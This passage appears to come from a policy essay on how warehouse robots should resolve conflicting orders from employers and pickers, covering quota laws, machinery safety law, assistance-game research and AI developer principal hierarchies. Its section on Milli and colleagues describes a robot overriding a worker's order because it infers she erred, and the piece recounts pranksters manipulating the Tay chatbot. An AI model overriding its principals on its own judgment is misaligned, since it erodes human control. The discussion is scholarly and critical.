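In one of the department's examples, a requirement to clear every package from a conveyor at the speed of the belt is a quota if the worker may be penalized for failing. Robots that deliver totes every two minutes set the pace much as a belt does. An employer who gives pickers no personal number, but writes up anyone whose totes pile up, has probably set a quota through the fleet manager and must disclose it. No ruling has yet confirmed this for robots.

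A worker who believes a quota has kept her from taking breaks can also ask for the last 90 days of her own work-speed data, which the employer must supply within 21 days. Records of when totes arrived and when she made her picks probably qualify if the employer can link them to her. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first request that year, or of a complaint about a quota, the punishment counts as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. She can make the complaint to the employer itself, so it again matters whether telling a robot counts as telling the employer.

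In the largest published test of the law, California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon in May 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses east of Los Angeles written notice of their quotas. 404 Media reports 46,697 violations at the ONT8 warehouse and 12,320 at ONT9, at $100 each, for a total of $5,901,700. Nearly 3,000 workers were affected between October 2023 and March 2024, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so the penalty was roughly $2,000 per worker.

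Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas and didn't need a quota system because it evaluates people against their peers over a long period. The Labor Commissioner's office answered that the legal definition depends on whether people must work at a set speed or face discipline. A worker at ONT8 or ONT9 said that people who missed their rate got a write-up or a verbal coaching, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024). Amazon appealed, and the commissioner promised to defend the citation at a hearing, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The hearing had not taken place by mid-2024, and no outcome appears to have been reported since, so the $5.9 million is best treated as a proposed penalty.

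The appeal won't settle how fast is too fast, because the citations concern missing notices, not the pace of work. Amazon's defence still matters for robots, because a system that compares pickers with one another doesn't need a figure like 300 in its settings, and an employer could sincerely report that it has no quota. Yet if everyone at the neighbouring stations speeds up, a picker has to work faster to avoid a warning, and she can't know the required rate in advance.

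KQED lists New York, Oregon and Washington among the states with similar laws, and Fortune (2024) adds Minnesota. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which took effect in June 2023, likewise requires written notice, gives workers access to their speed data and forbids quotas that prevent breaks or toilet use.

None of this requires an employer to slow a robot down. The employer could keep the totes coming at 300 an hour and stop holding the picker to that number. This implies that the schedule in the fleet manager and the standard in her personnel record must be separate settings, so that one can change without the other.

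Business groups opposed AB 701 as unnecessary and warned that it would lead to more litigation, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The first objection has some merit, since California already required breaks and safe conditions. But a worker who doesn't know her quota can hardly show that it keeps her from taking a break, a problem the notice rule addresses. The litigation warning is harder to assess because the biggest case has no reported result.

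### Stopping, contact and pace in machine-safety law

Machine-safety law is the one field where the rules apply directly to a machine's commands. In the EU, the duties fall first on the manufacturer. The Machinery Directive of 2006 governs them until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace it. Under both, a stop control must have priority over the start controls, and any emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. At station 6, an order of authority that let the fleet manager override an emergency stop, to load the six o'clock lorry or for any other reason, would be unlawful.

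The regulation also contains new requirements for machines that share space with people. Manufacturers must address the risk of contact and the psychological stress that the interaction may cause. The regulation keeps older ergonomic principles, including that designers should avoid a work rate set by the machine. Designers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as they can, but this principle gives the picker no right to a slower robot. It does give a buyer a reason to ask the manufacturer how a person at a station can control when the next tote comes.

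Employers have a matching duty under Directive 89/391. They must fit the work to the person who does it, partly to relieve monotony and the effects of "work at a predetermined work-rate", and must consider a worker's capabilities when they give her a task. This suggests that employers who program the same two-minute interval for every picker, without ever considering whether some of them can keep it up, would struggle to show that they had met this duty. But the duty is general and sets no maximum rate, so an inspector could criticise the lack of any assessment far more easily than the figure of 300.

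An employer that connects a language model to robots it already owns should check whether it has taken on a manufacturer's legal duties. Under the regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on those duties for the part affected. Broadly, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises a risk so much that the machine needs further protective measures. Spoken commands that only change the order of deliveries may well not meet this test, but commands that alter the robot's speed or the distance it keeps from people are more likely to meet it.

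The detailed requirements are in technical standards such as ISO 10218:2025. Its first part covers industrial robots, and its second covers complete robot installations, including work in which people and robots share a space. The standard is voluntary, but in the EU a standard gains legal weight once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, because manufacturers who follow it are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In the US, OSHA has no dedicated standard for robots and relies largely on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. A published standard can help show that a hazard was recognised.

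ISO 10218 is the relevant standard for an arm at a shared bench, but the robot that carries totes to station 6 is a driverless truck, and the main standard for those is ISO 3691-4. A buyer who asks only about ISO 10218 may get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to the truck.

Humanoids fit neither standard well. A wheeled robot normally comes to rest when it loses power, but a robot that has to balance may fall on the person who stopped it. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control. Until it is finished, a factory that tries out such robots still has to assess the risk itself, agree with the vendor on what a safe stop is, and provide one.

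### Matters that need agreement or consultation

In Germany the employer may need the consent of the works council, a body elected by the employees. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over a list of matters that legislation or a collective agreement doesn't already settle. The two that bear on robots are the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the detail of health and safety measures within the legal framework. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement.

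The Federal Labour Court reads the monitoring clause broadly, so a device can fall under it if it is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer bought it to do. Fleet management software that records when a particular picker finished each tote would very probably qualify, as would a robot that stores who told it to do what. This suggests that a German employer with a works council can't simply switch on an order of authority that depends on such records. The council's right is less clear for the throughput target itself, and it doesn't generally extend to the decision to buy robots. The right doesn't exist where employees haven't elected a council. German employers have long complained that the court's reading brings almost any new software under the clause and slows its introduction. That is a fair description of the drawback, although most modern workplace software does record who did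 what.

The rest of the EU has a weaker common minimum. Directive 89/391 obliges employers to consult workers or their representatives, in advance and in good time, on any measure that may substantially affect safety and health, expressly including the planning and introduction of new technologies. Representatives can propose measures and appeal to the safety authority if they consider the employer's measures inadequate, but the employer still decides. By inference, an employer would have to consult before shortening the interval between totes or letting a robot accept spoken requests.

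American workers get comparable influence mainly through union contracts. Some contracts give workers a broader right to refuse work than the federal rule does, but OSHA cannot enforce that broader right.

### Laws on software that manages people

Most laws on algorithmic management cover decisions about workers, such as their schedules, scores or dismissal, and do not address what the robots working beside them do.

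Governor Gavin Newsom signed the newest of these laws, California's SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If such a system assists the decision, a person must oversee and verify it, and the employer must tell the worker that the system was used. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, but workers cannot sue under it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

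If software reads a robot's log, finds that the picker averaged 240 and drafts a warning, SB 947 requires a person to verify the warning. Whether that person must also look at the conditions behind the number, such as a run of tipped totes or a colleague's absence, is likely to be disputed. SB 947 does not govern which commands a robot follows, so it does not stop a robot in California from ignoring the picker's request for fewer totes.

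Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion and required advance notice that an automated system was in use. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools and did not directly address misuse. He also thought its restrictions were too broad, because they might deprive employers of a useful way to reward high performers, and he expected forthcoming privacy regulations to cover part of the ground. The 2026 act meets much of that criticism by covering only discipline and dismissal, but this also means that it does not apply until a worker is already in trouble over a target.

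California governor Gavin Newsom signed only some of the eight AI bills that unions had demanded, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*. One of the measures he signed bans employers from using AI to predict a worker's emotional state from biometric data, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a similar ban for workplaces, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A tote robot that slowed down when the picker's face or voice suggested she was upset would conflict with both laws. Having the robot respond to her requests instead would avoid the problem. The EU ban doesn't cover detecting fatigue, because the act doesn't class physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions.

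The AI Act's other workplace duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that monitors and evaluates workers or allocates tasks based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. Fleet-management software that learns which workers are fast and sends them more totes may fit that description, while software that sends totes wherever there is a gap probably doesn't. Employers who use a high-risk system must inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* contrasts these duties with the heavier obligations on providers. The employer appoints the person who oversees the system and does not have to appoint the picker.

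These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, as part of the "digital omnibus" package of amendments. An employer should check the amended text before planning around either date.

Two other EU laws leave gaps for warehouse staff. The Platform Work Directive gives people rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest them. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It covers only work through platforms such as delivery apps, so it gives no rights to a picker with an ordinary employment contract. Data protection law does cover her, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers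 at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets.

The proposed Quality Jobs Act is supposed to fill some of these gaps. The Commission's second consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026. It covered algorithmic management and four other areas, including safety and subcontracting, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano report that at the end of November the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December. Even then it would only be a proposal, which Parliament and the member states would have to negotiate, so an employer writing an order of authority now has no duties under it.

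In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on algorithmic management by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Parliament wants the introduction of systems that directly affect task allocation to count as a decision likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation. Employers would also have to assess algorithmic systems for "undue pressure put on workers", according to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). A fleet manager that allocates totes could fit both descriptions. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to go further by including a duty to suspend harmful systems and keeping employers responsible when they buy their software from a vendor.

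According to Pape's summary, BusinessEurope, which represents employers, cautions that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiation between employers and unions. It considers job quality in Europe generally good already. The warning about negotiation deserves attention in a warehouse, because legislators can't know whether twelve seconds a unit is reasonable at a particular station, and the people who work there might. That argument is weaker at a site where the workers have nobody to negotiate for them.

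## Rules for choosing between conflicting orders

EU machinery law protects the emergency stop and some US states limit quotas, but neither sets how often totes should arrive at station 6. The employer has to choose a rule for conflicts over questions like this. It could decide that its own orders always prevail, or that the nearest worker's do. It could give each side final authority over different subjects. Or it could have the robot weigh everyone's interests and do what it judges best overall.

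### Four rules at station 6

If the employer's orders always take priority, the robot keeps bringing totes every two minutes even when the picker asks for 240 units an hour. This rule is easy to build because tote robots mostly work this way already. But a lawful version needs an exception for the emergency stop, and the rule works only if the employer gives one order at a time. If a supervisor agrees to 240 for the afternoon while the fleet manager still has the rate set at 300, the rule doesn't settle which to follow, because both orders come from the employer.

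If the robot obeys the nearest worker, it comes every two and a half minutes. This helps the picker only if the rule binds the fleet manager too. Otherwise, a second robot may bring the missing totes. Distance is also a poor test of who should be in charge, because the person nearest a robot in the aisle may be a visiting lorry driver. Workers disagree with one another as well, and a packer with nothing left to pack may want station 6 to go faster.

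One rule is to divide authority by subject, so that each person has the final say on some matters. The picker might control how fast the robot drives near her and how close it comes, while the employer might control which totes go to which station. The interval between totes affects both the strain on her shoulder and the lorry's schedule, so someone has to decide explicitly who controls it. Under this rule, disputes tend to be about which subject a request belongs to. If the picker says "Slow down", she could mean the robot's driving speed, which she controls, or the flow of totes, which she may not.

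A robot that weighs everyone's interests would be more flexible. It might grant a request for 240 on a quiet morning and refuse it an hour before the lorry leaves. But someone has to assign numbers to a sore shoulder and a late parcel before the robot can compare them, and neither the picker nor her supervisor can easily predict what it will do.

### The case for the employer

The simplest argument for putting the employer's orders first is that the employer owns the robot, and people generally decide how their own equipment works. This argument supports the employer's choice of what the robot carries much better than its choice of how hard a picker works. Owning a machine has never settled how it may affect the people around it. For example, an employer can't remove the guards from its own conveyor. The employer also pays for the picker's time, but few employment contracts specify a pace,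 such as twelve seconds a unit.

Liability is a better argument for putting the employer's orders first. The employer answers for late deliveries, damaged stock and many of the injuries on its site, and it seems unfair to hold a firm responsible for a machine that takes orders from somebody else. A picker who sends a robot down a blocked aisle won't pay for the broken shelving. The argument is strong where the employer bears the loss but weaker for strain injuries, because the picker still has a bad shoulder whatever the employer or its insurer pays. An employer that is liable for injuries also has its own reason to want a robot that responds when someone objects.

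The coordination argument is the hardest to answer. Suppose six stations fill the six o'clock lorry at 300 units an hour each. If the picker at station 6 slows to 240 and the load stays the same, her five colleagues have to speed up to 312 without having been asked. A site does need to resolve such conflicts in one place, but it can still take requests from the floor into account there. It can plan around a station limited to 240 just as a fleet manager plans around a flat battery or a blocked aisle. The need for coordination is a reason not to have each robot obey whoever is beside it, but it does little to show whether 300 is the right rate.

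Employers also worry about misuse. Workers could send a robot on private errands, steer the heavy totes to a colleague they dislike, or slow a line to win an argument with management. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a paper on robots that act for several people, describes a well-known case from outside the workplace. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, but its users wanted entertainment, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

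Unlike Tay's users, however, pickers aren't anonymous. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem would not have arisen if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive remarks. A warehouse can likewise record who gave the robot each instruction. But a log of names also discourages people from raising safety objections. Employers can misuse robots too, for instance by shortening the tote interval during breaks, and giving employers priority does not prevent that.

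### The case for the worker

The picker works next to the robot, unlike the person who set its target. If 300 units an hour is too fast, she is the one who strains a tendon, while the employer gains the extra sixty units. A rule that leaves the decision to the party that gains from speed will tend to make the robot too fast. This is a strong argument for letting the picker control how the robot moves near her, but a weaker one for letting her set the pace, because people don't always avoid the harms they are most exposed to. A picker on a productivity bonus might ask for a tote every ninety seconds and injure herself sooner than she would at 300 units an hour.

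She also has local knowledge that the software lacks, as did the managers who overrode Amazon's staffing software. But she may not know that the lorry is leaving early or that station 5 has a new starter. Her local knowledge is a good reason for the robot to pass on what she says and for somebody to act on it quickly. It justifies letting her command the robot only when there is no time to ask or nobody else could know better.

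The argument from unequal power concerns the whole arrangement. Management chose the robot, set the target and can read the records, while the picker chose neither the robot nor the target and can't read the records. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that power over AI systems works largely through information. Developers and firms know how a system operates, while the people it affects often can't inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its objectives. On a warehouse floor, the robot may also take away some of the picker's existing power. A supervisor who wanted her to pull a cart faster had to come over and discuss it, but totes piling up at her station put pressure on her to speed up without any discussion.

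Even if the balance of power between workers and employer should change, the robot may not be the right place to change it. A robot that obeys the nearest worker gives power to whoever is nearby, including the loudest person on the shift, and does nothing for a picker whose problem is her contract or wage. Unions, works councils and legislation are better suited to changing the balance. But a robot that always follows the fleet manager isn't neutral either, since it enforces the existing balance every two minutes.

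Most of these arguments are convincing about one subject and weak about others. The picker's exposure to harm supports giving her control over how the robot moves near her body. The employer's ownership and its role in coordinating the work support giving it control over routes, priorities and destinations. Neither side has a decisive claim to set the pace of work. This favours dividing authority by subject over giving one side priority on every subject. Pace is the subject that most needs a procedure for settling disagreements.

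### When a robot treats orders as evidence

A robot might avoid a fixed division by working out what people want and acting on that. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, so a robot that infers the aims might do better than one that follows the orders. In one of their examples, a car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

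The model has one person and one robot with the same goal. Only the person knows how much she values each feature of an outcome, such as speed or comfort. At each step she orders an action and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. She is "noisily rational", meaning she usually orders what is best for her but sometimes errs, and serious errors are less likely than minor ones. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to her and *β* measures how erratic she is. When *β* is close to zero she almost never errs, and when it is very large her orders are practically random.

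Suppose the picker owns the warehouse, so nobody else's wishes matter. Either 240 or 300 units an hour is better for her by two points of value, and the robot starts with no idea which. If *β* is 2, she orders the better rate 73% of the time. After one order for 240, the robot should be 73% confident that 240 is better, and after a second, 88% confident. On the third day she orders 300. The robot's confidence in 240 falls back to 73%, so if it acts on its estimate, it will choose 240 and disobey her.

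Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows a person's order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra value it achieves compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys therefore has no autonomy advantage. They proved that a robot that has a correct model and averages over what the person's past orders suggest about her preferences never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. Blind obedience does equally well only if she never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only orders to take the best available action. More erratic people eventually gained more from such a robot, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

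These rules depend on the robot having a correct model of the picker's preferences. Suppose the model contains a single feature, units per hour, and the station can run at 180, 240 or 300. Under this model, 300 is best for her if she values output, and 180 is best if she dislikes it. No preference that the model can represent makes 240 the best choice, so the robot will never grant a request for 240, however often she repeats it. If the designers add a feature for physical strain, which rises steeply between 240 and 300, the model can represent a preference for 240.

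In the simulations, too, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had just followed orders. Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more and eventually performed as well as possible. Warehouse software typically records output and lateness but not strain, so a robot that learned from those records would tend to dismiss requests about the picker's health.

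Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates whether it would have followed each one if it had heard no others. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The check works with a method that picks the preferences that make the orders most probable. This method is at least as obedient to a first order as any alternative, and its choices don't change if it misjudges how erratic the person is. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

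The paper has only one human, so applying it to the picker and her employer is a large extension. If a robot receives 240 from her and 300 from the fleet manager, and treats both as noisy reports of a single preference, it will attribute the disagreement to error, although both parties may know what they want. Erring on the side of obedience doesn't help, because obeying one of them means disobeying the other.

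More recent theory often still assumes that the person and the assistant share one reward. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which presents the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, even if the person's preferences change from round to round. Even with a shared reward, an efficient method can guarantee only about 63% of the value of the best joint plan, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

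### Adding up two people's interests

Fickinger and colleagues dropped the assumption of a shared goal. In what they call a multi-principal assistance game, a robot acts for several people with different preferences, which it must learn and combine. They mostly have the robot maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, though it could instead maximise the payoff of the worst-off person.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to station 6. Suppose the station can run at 300, 270 or 240 units an hour, and each side divides ten points among the three rates to show how much it values them. The employer gives 6 points to 300, 4 to 270 and none to 240. The picker gives none to 300, 4 to 270 and 6 to 240. The 270 rate has the highest total, with 8 points against 6 for each of the others. Knowing the favourite would be enough if the robot served a single person, but here a robot that learned only each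 side's favourite would never find 270, because neither side likes it best.

Adding the points up equally is itself a decision. If one side counts three times as much as the other, the totals change:

| Weight of employer to picker | 300 an hour | 270 an hour | 240 an hour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 300 |
| 1 to 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 270 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 240 |

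Everyone's preferences are the same in all three rows, and only the weights change. The robot abandons the compromise as soon as one side counts more than twice as much as the other, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the dispute in advance. The picker might also find the weighting harder to contest than a plain rule that management prevails, because in all three rows a supervisor could truthfully say that the robot considered her interests.

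Even giving each side ten points assumes that the dispute matters equally to both. The designers also have to decide whose points to count. If the five other pickers would have to speed up, their points arguably belong in the total, as do those of customers waiting for parcels. A different formula can also give a different answer from the same scores. For example, a robot that protected whichever side did worst would choose 270 whatever the weights in the table. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues, finds that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the formula the designers choose for combining people's interests.

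### Why people misstate what they want

When a robot adds up scores, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose their scores have equal weight and the employer puts all ten of its points on 300. If the picker scores honestly, the totals are 10 for 300, 4 for the compromise and 6 for 240, so the employer gets its way. If she puts all ten of her points on 240 instead, 300 and 240 tie at 10. The compromise, which would have won if both sides had scored honestly, gets 0, and the robot has no better basis for choosing between the two extremes than chance.

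Better scoring won't remove the incentive to act strategically. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost any procedure for making a collective choice gives somebody a reason to act strategically in some situation. The exceptions are procedures that allow only two possible outcomes and procedures in which one person decides. If the procedure involves chance, it can also draw lots between arrangements of these kinds. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), an earlier paper with the same title by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, applied this result to robots that learn from what several people do.

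The researchers also showed how easily someone can mislead a robot of this type. They simulated a robot that learned from two people's movements on a small grid, and their program quickly found the misleading demonstration that would help one of them most. The person overstates their preference so that the average matches what they actually want. A picker who wants 240 and knows that the employer has asked for 300 can ask for 180, which brings the average to 240. The employer can then ask for 420 to bring it back to 300.

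An employer can use both of Gibbard's exceptions. It could offer a station just two rates, say 300 and 240, and let its pickers vote, so that none gains by voting against her real preference. Or it could let one person decide each subject, as divided authority does. This protects against misstated preferences only if the subjects don't affect one another. For example, a picker can stop the robot but can't adjust the flow of totes, so if she has no workable way to ask for a slower pace, some of her stops will really be pace requests. A site with an unusual number of stops late in the shift should look at the pace before it accuses anyone of misuse.

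People also have less reason to mislead a robot if their demonstrations affect their own rewards. Fickinger and colleagues call a process "collegial" when people obtain enough of their rewards through their own work and the robot learns by watching them do it. Suppose the picker demonstrates a pace by working at it. On the ten-point scale above, she loses at least two points by working at any rate other than 240, and nothing the robot does in response can be worth more than six. If her own work matters more than three times as much to her as the robot's later behaviour, she can't gain by misleading it. Giving people's own work less weight than this still reduces the incentive to mislead. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to vote strategically fell from a third to a ninth when the demonstration counted as much as the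 robot's action.

A picker's ordinary shifts could meet this condition, since she feels the effects of every hour she works. A one-week trial that sets the pace for the next year would not, because she could work artificially slowly for that week to get a bearable pace for the year. Workers who slow down while somebody times a job do so for the same reason. A quota distorts the evidence in the opposite direction, because a picker who keeps up with 300 to avoid a warning shows mainly that she wants to keep her job. The employer's side of the exchange is hardly collegial, since typing 300 into a settings page takes no effort and strains nobody in the office.

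### How AI developers rank deployers and users

Companies that make language models already combine a ranking with protected subjects. When a developer builds a chatbot on another company's model, the developer and its users both give the model instructions, and these can conflict. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should handle such conflicts, ranks OpenAI's rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third, although developers and users can change most of the defaults.

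OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

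In such a ranking, a protection for users is safe from being overridden by the developer only if it is set at a level the developer can't change. OpenAI calls its top level "root", and only OpenAI can write rules there. According to Mowshowitz, the updated description of that level puts more emphasis on not exposing private information or violating applicable laws.

Anthropic names three principals for its model Claude: the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. Researchers use benchmarks to test whether models reliably follow such rankings.

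OpenAI also doesn't want models to choose instructions by weighing the good of society. It wrote in March 2026 that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A robot vendor that shipped fixed weights for workers and employers would be in a similar position, since it would be deciding how hard people work in warehouses it has never seen.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. But a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The robot did this on the third day, when it inferred that the picker's order for 300 units an hour was a mistake and brought 240. Under OpenAI's approach, it could have pointed out that she usually preferred 240 and then followed her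 decision.

### How far the employer and the picker fit those roles

The employer deploys the robot, so it fits the role of developer or operator fairly well. The picker resembles a user because she talks to the robot, but only partly. Anthropic's constitution compares an operator to an employer, Claude to a member of staff and the user to a member of the public, whereas a warehouse picker is a member of staff herself.

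A company has reason to treat chatbot customers well even where no rule protects them, because they can leave and it usually wants them to be satisfied with the conversation. The picker has less leverage because she didn't choose the robot and can't easily leave it, and her employer may want her to pick more units than she wants to. Letting the deployer decide wherever no protection applies is therefore riskier for her than for the customer, so she should have more protections.

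In another respect the picker has a weaker claim than the customer. What a chatbot user asks for mostly affects the user, but a request for 240 affects five other stations and a lorry, so the picker should not have all the freedom that chatbot users have over their own conversations. Using the microphone also can't determine a person's role, because a supervisor speaks to the robot through the same channel as the picker but with the employer's authority.

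Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's updated Model Spec moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This may be reasonable for a chatbot that edits its user's files. On a shared floor, a robot making a delivery can bruise an ankle or block an exit, and these side effects fall on people who didn't order the delivery. Whoever assigns the task shouldn't be able to waive the duty on their behalf.

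Under the update, models also must not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. At station 6, this would mean the fleet manager can't send a second robot to make up for one the picker has legitimately slowed.

Many people on the floor never speak to the robot. The cleaner who crosses its path and the packer who has to work at its pace don't fit the role of user, but LaCroix argues that affected people can also be principals. On his account, a system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend or value, only to some degree and only with particular principals, so it can serve one of them well while working against another. He distinguishes "shareholders", who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects, and accepts that the groups overlap. The picker belongs to both, while the cleaner is probably only a stakeholder. LaCroix expects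 the most serious conflicts where the two groups are separate.

AI developers recognise such people too, but give them a lesser status. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its aims, and Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties who aren't its principals. Counting someone's interests is different from following their instructions. The cleaner has an overwhelming claim not to be hit by the robot, but that doesn't obviously entitle her to tell it which tote to fetch. LaCroix goes further than the developers and wants affected people to be able to contest a system's objectives. For the picker, that would mean being able to challenge the figure of 300, as well as having a robot that drives around her carefully.

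The ranking for chatbots also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic writing a top level that companies building on their models can't edit. A tote robot has no equivalent beyond the functions that machinery law reserves. Its vendor could lock in further protections, but the vendor's customer is the employer, and a competitor may offer a robot without them. If the employer writes the top level, it can also rewrite it during the next busy season, when the picker is most likely to need its protections.

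## Which worker requests to obey, weigh or pass on

An employer that divides authority by subject still has to specify how the robot responds when somebody speaks to it. The table below gives proposed rules for a floor like the one around station 6. They draw on car assembly, construction, offshore drilling and research on robots that decline orders, but nobody appears to have tested the full set on robots. The time limits are starting values for a site to adjust. The safety lead is a named person on each shift who can declare a hazard cleared, and the supervisor is the person responsible for the shift's output.

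| Request | Default response | Who may override | Time limit | What the site records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request | Stop, whoever asks | Nobody | At once | Time, place and robot, but no name |
| Manager's order to resume after a stop | Stay still until the person who stopped the robot, or the safety lead, releases it | Nobody else, and no software | Safety lead arrives within 5 minutes; no automatic restart | What the safety lead found |
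| Safety objection | Hold the task, offer a safer way to do it, call the safety lead | Safety lead, after looking | Reply in 2 minutes, decision in 15; the hold lasts until then | Objection, decision and reason |
| Pace request, up to 15% slower | Grant it for up to three hours | Supervisor, if the station is a bottleneck or too many others have slowed | From the next tote | Station, rate and hours; the quota falls to match |
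| Pace request, beyond 15% | Grant 15% and pass on the rest | Supervisor | 10 minutes; without an answer, the request takes effect, down to 225 units an hour | Request, decision and reason |
| Task request | Keep to assigned priorities unless the detour takes under a minute and makes no job late | Supervisor; anyone in an emergency | Answer at once | Refusals and reasons |
| Two workers disagree | On motion, follow the more cautious; otherwise keep to the current plan | Safety lead on motion, supervisor on the rest | 5 minutes | Both requests and the decision |
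| Speech not addressed to the robot | Ignore it, except for a call to stop | Nobody | Delete at once | Nothing |

When a worker's "slow down" could mean either the robot's driving speed or the flow of totes, the robot can immediately drive more slowly, which adds a few seconds, and ask whether the worker also wants fewer totes. If a request might concern safety, the robot should treat it as a safety objection until somebody finds otherwise.

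### Toyota's andon cord

The closest precedent is the andon cord in Toyota's car plants. A worker who notices a fault pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights her station's number on a board and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving while the leader has roughly 5 to 30 seconds to respond, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). If the leader solves the problem in that time, he or she pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops at the next fixed position, where each worker has just finished a complete job. Only one segment stops, because small buffers, totaling no more than about ten minutes, keep the next segment supplied.

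Toyota built in the delay between pulling the cord and stopping the line for problems like a badly fitted seatbelt. A robot about to roll over someone's foot has to stop immediately, so the cord is a poor model for stop requests. It suits safety objections and pace requests better, because somebody usually has a minute or two to come and look. Toyota lists a "work delay" among the reasons for pulling the cord, alongside faulty equipment and poor quality, so at least on paper, a worker who can't keep up can pull it just as a worker with a defective part can.

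Schifferes (2007) reported for the BBC in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Gemba Academy, a training firm, puts the Kentucky figure much higher, at 5,000 pulls a day, based on its virtual tour. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different things, but both are at least a thousand times Ford's.

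Ford can't have had a thousand times fewer problems than Toyota. Schifferes blamed the difference on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, author of several books on Toyota, gave a fuller explanation in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, later updated). Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and had created team leaders with no station of their own, so that they could respond when a worker pulled the cord. Then its finance department announced that it would compare Dearborn with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and would abolish the role if it didn't prove worthwhile. Liker thinks the scheme failed because of the old relationship between workers and management, and would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

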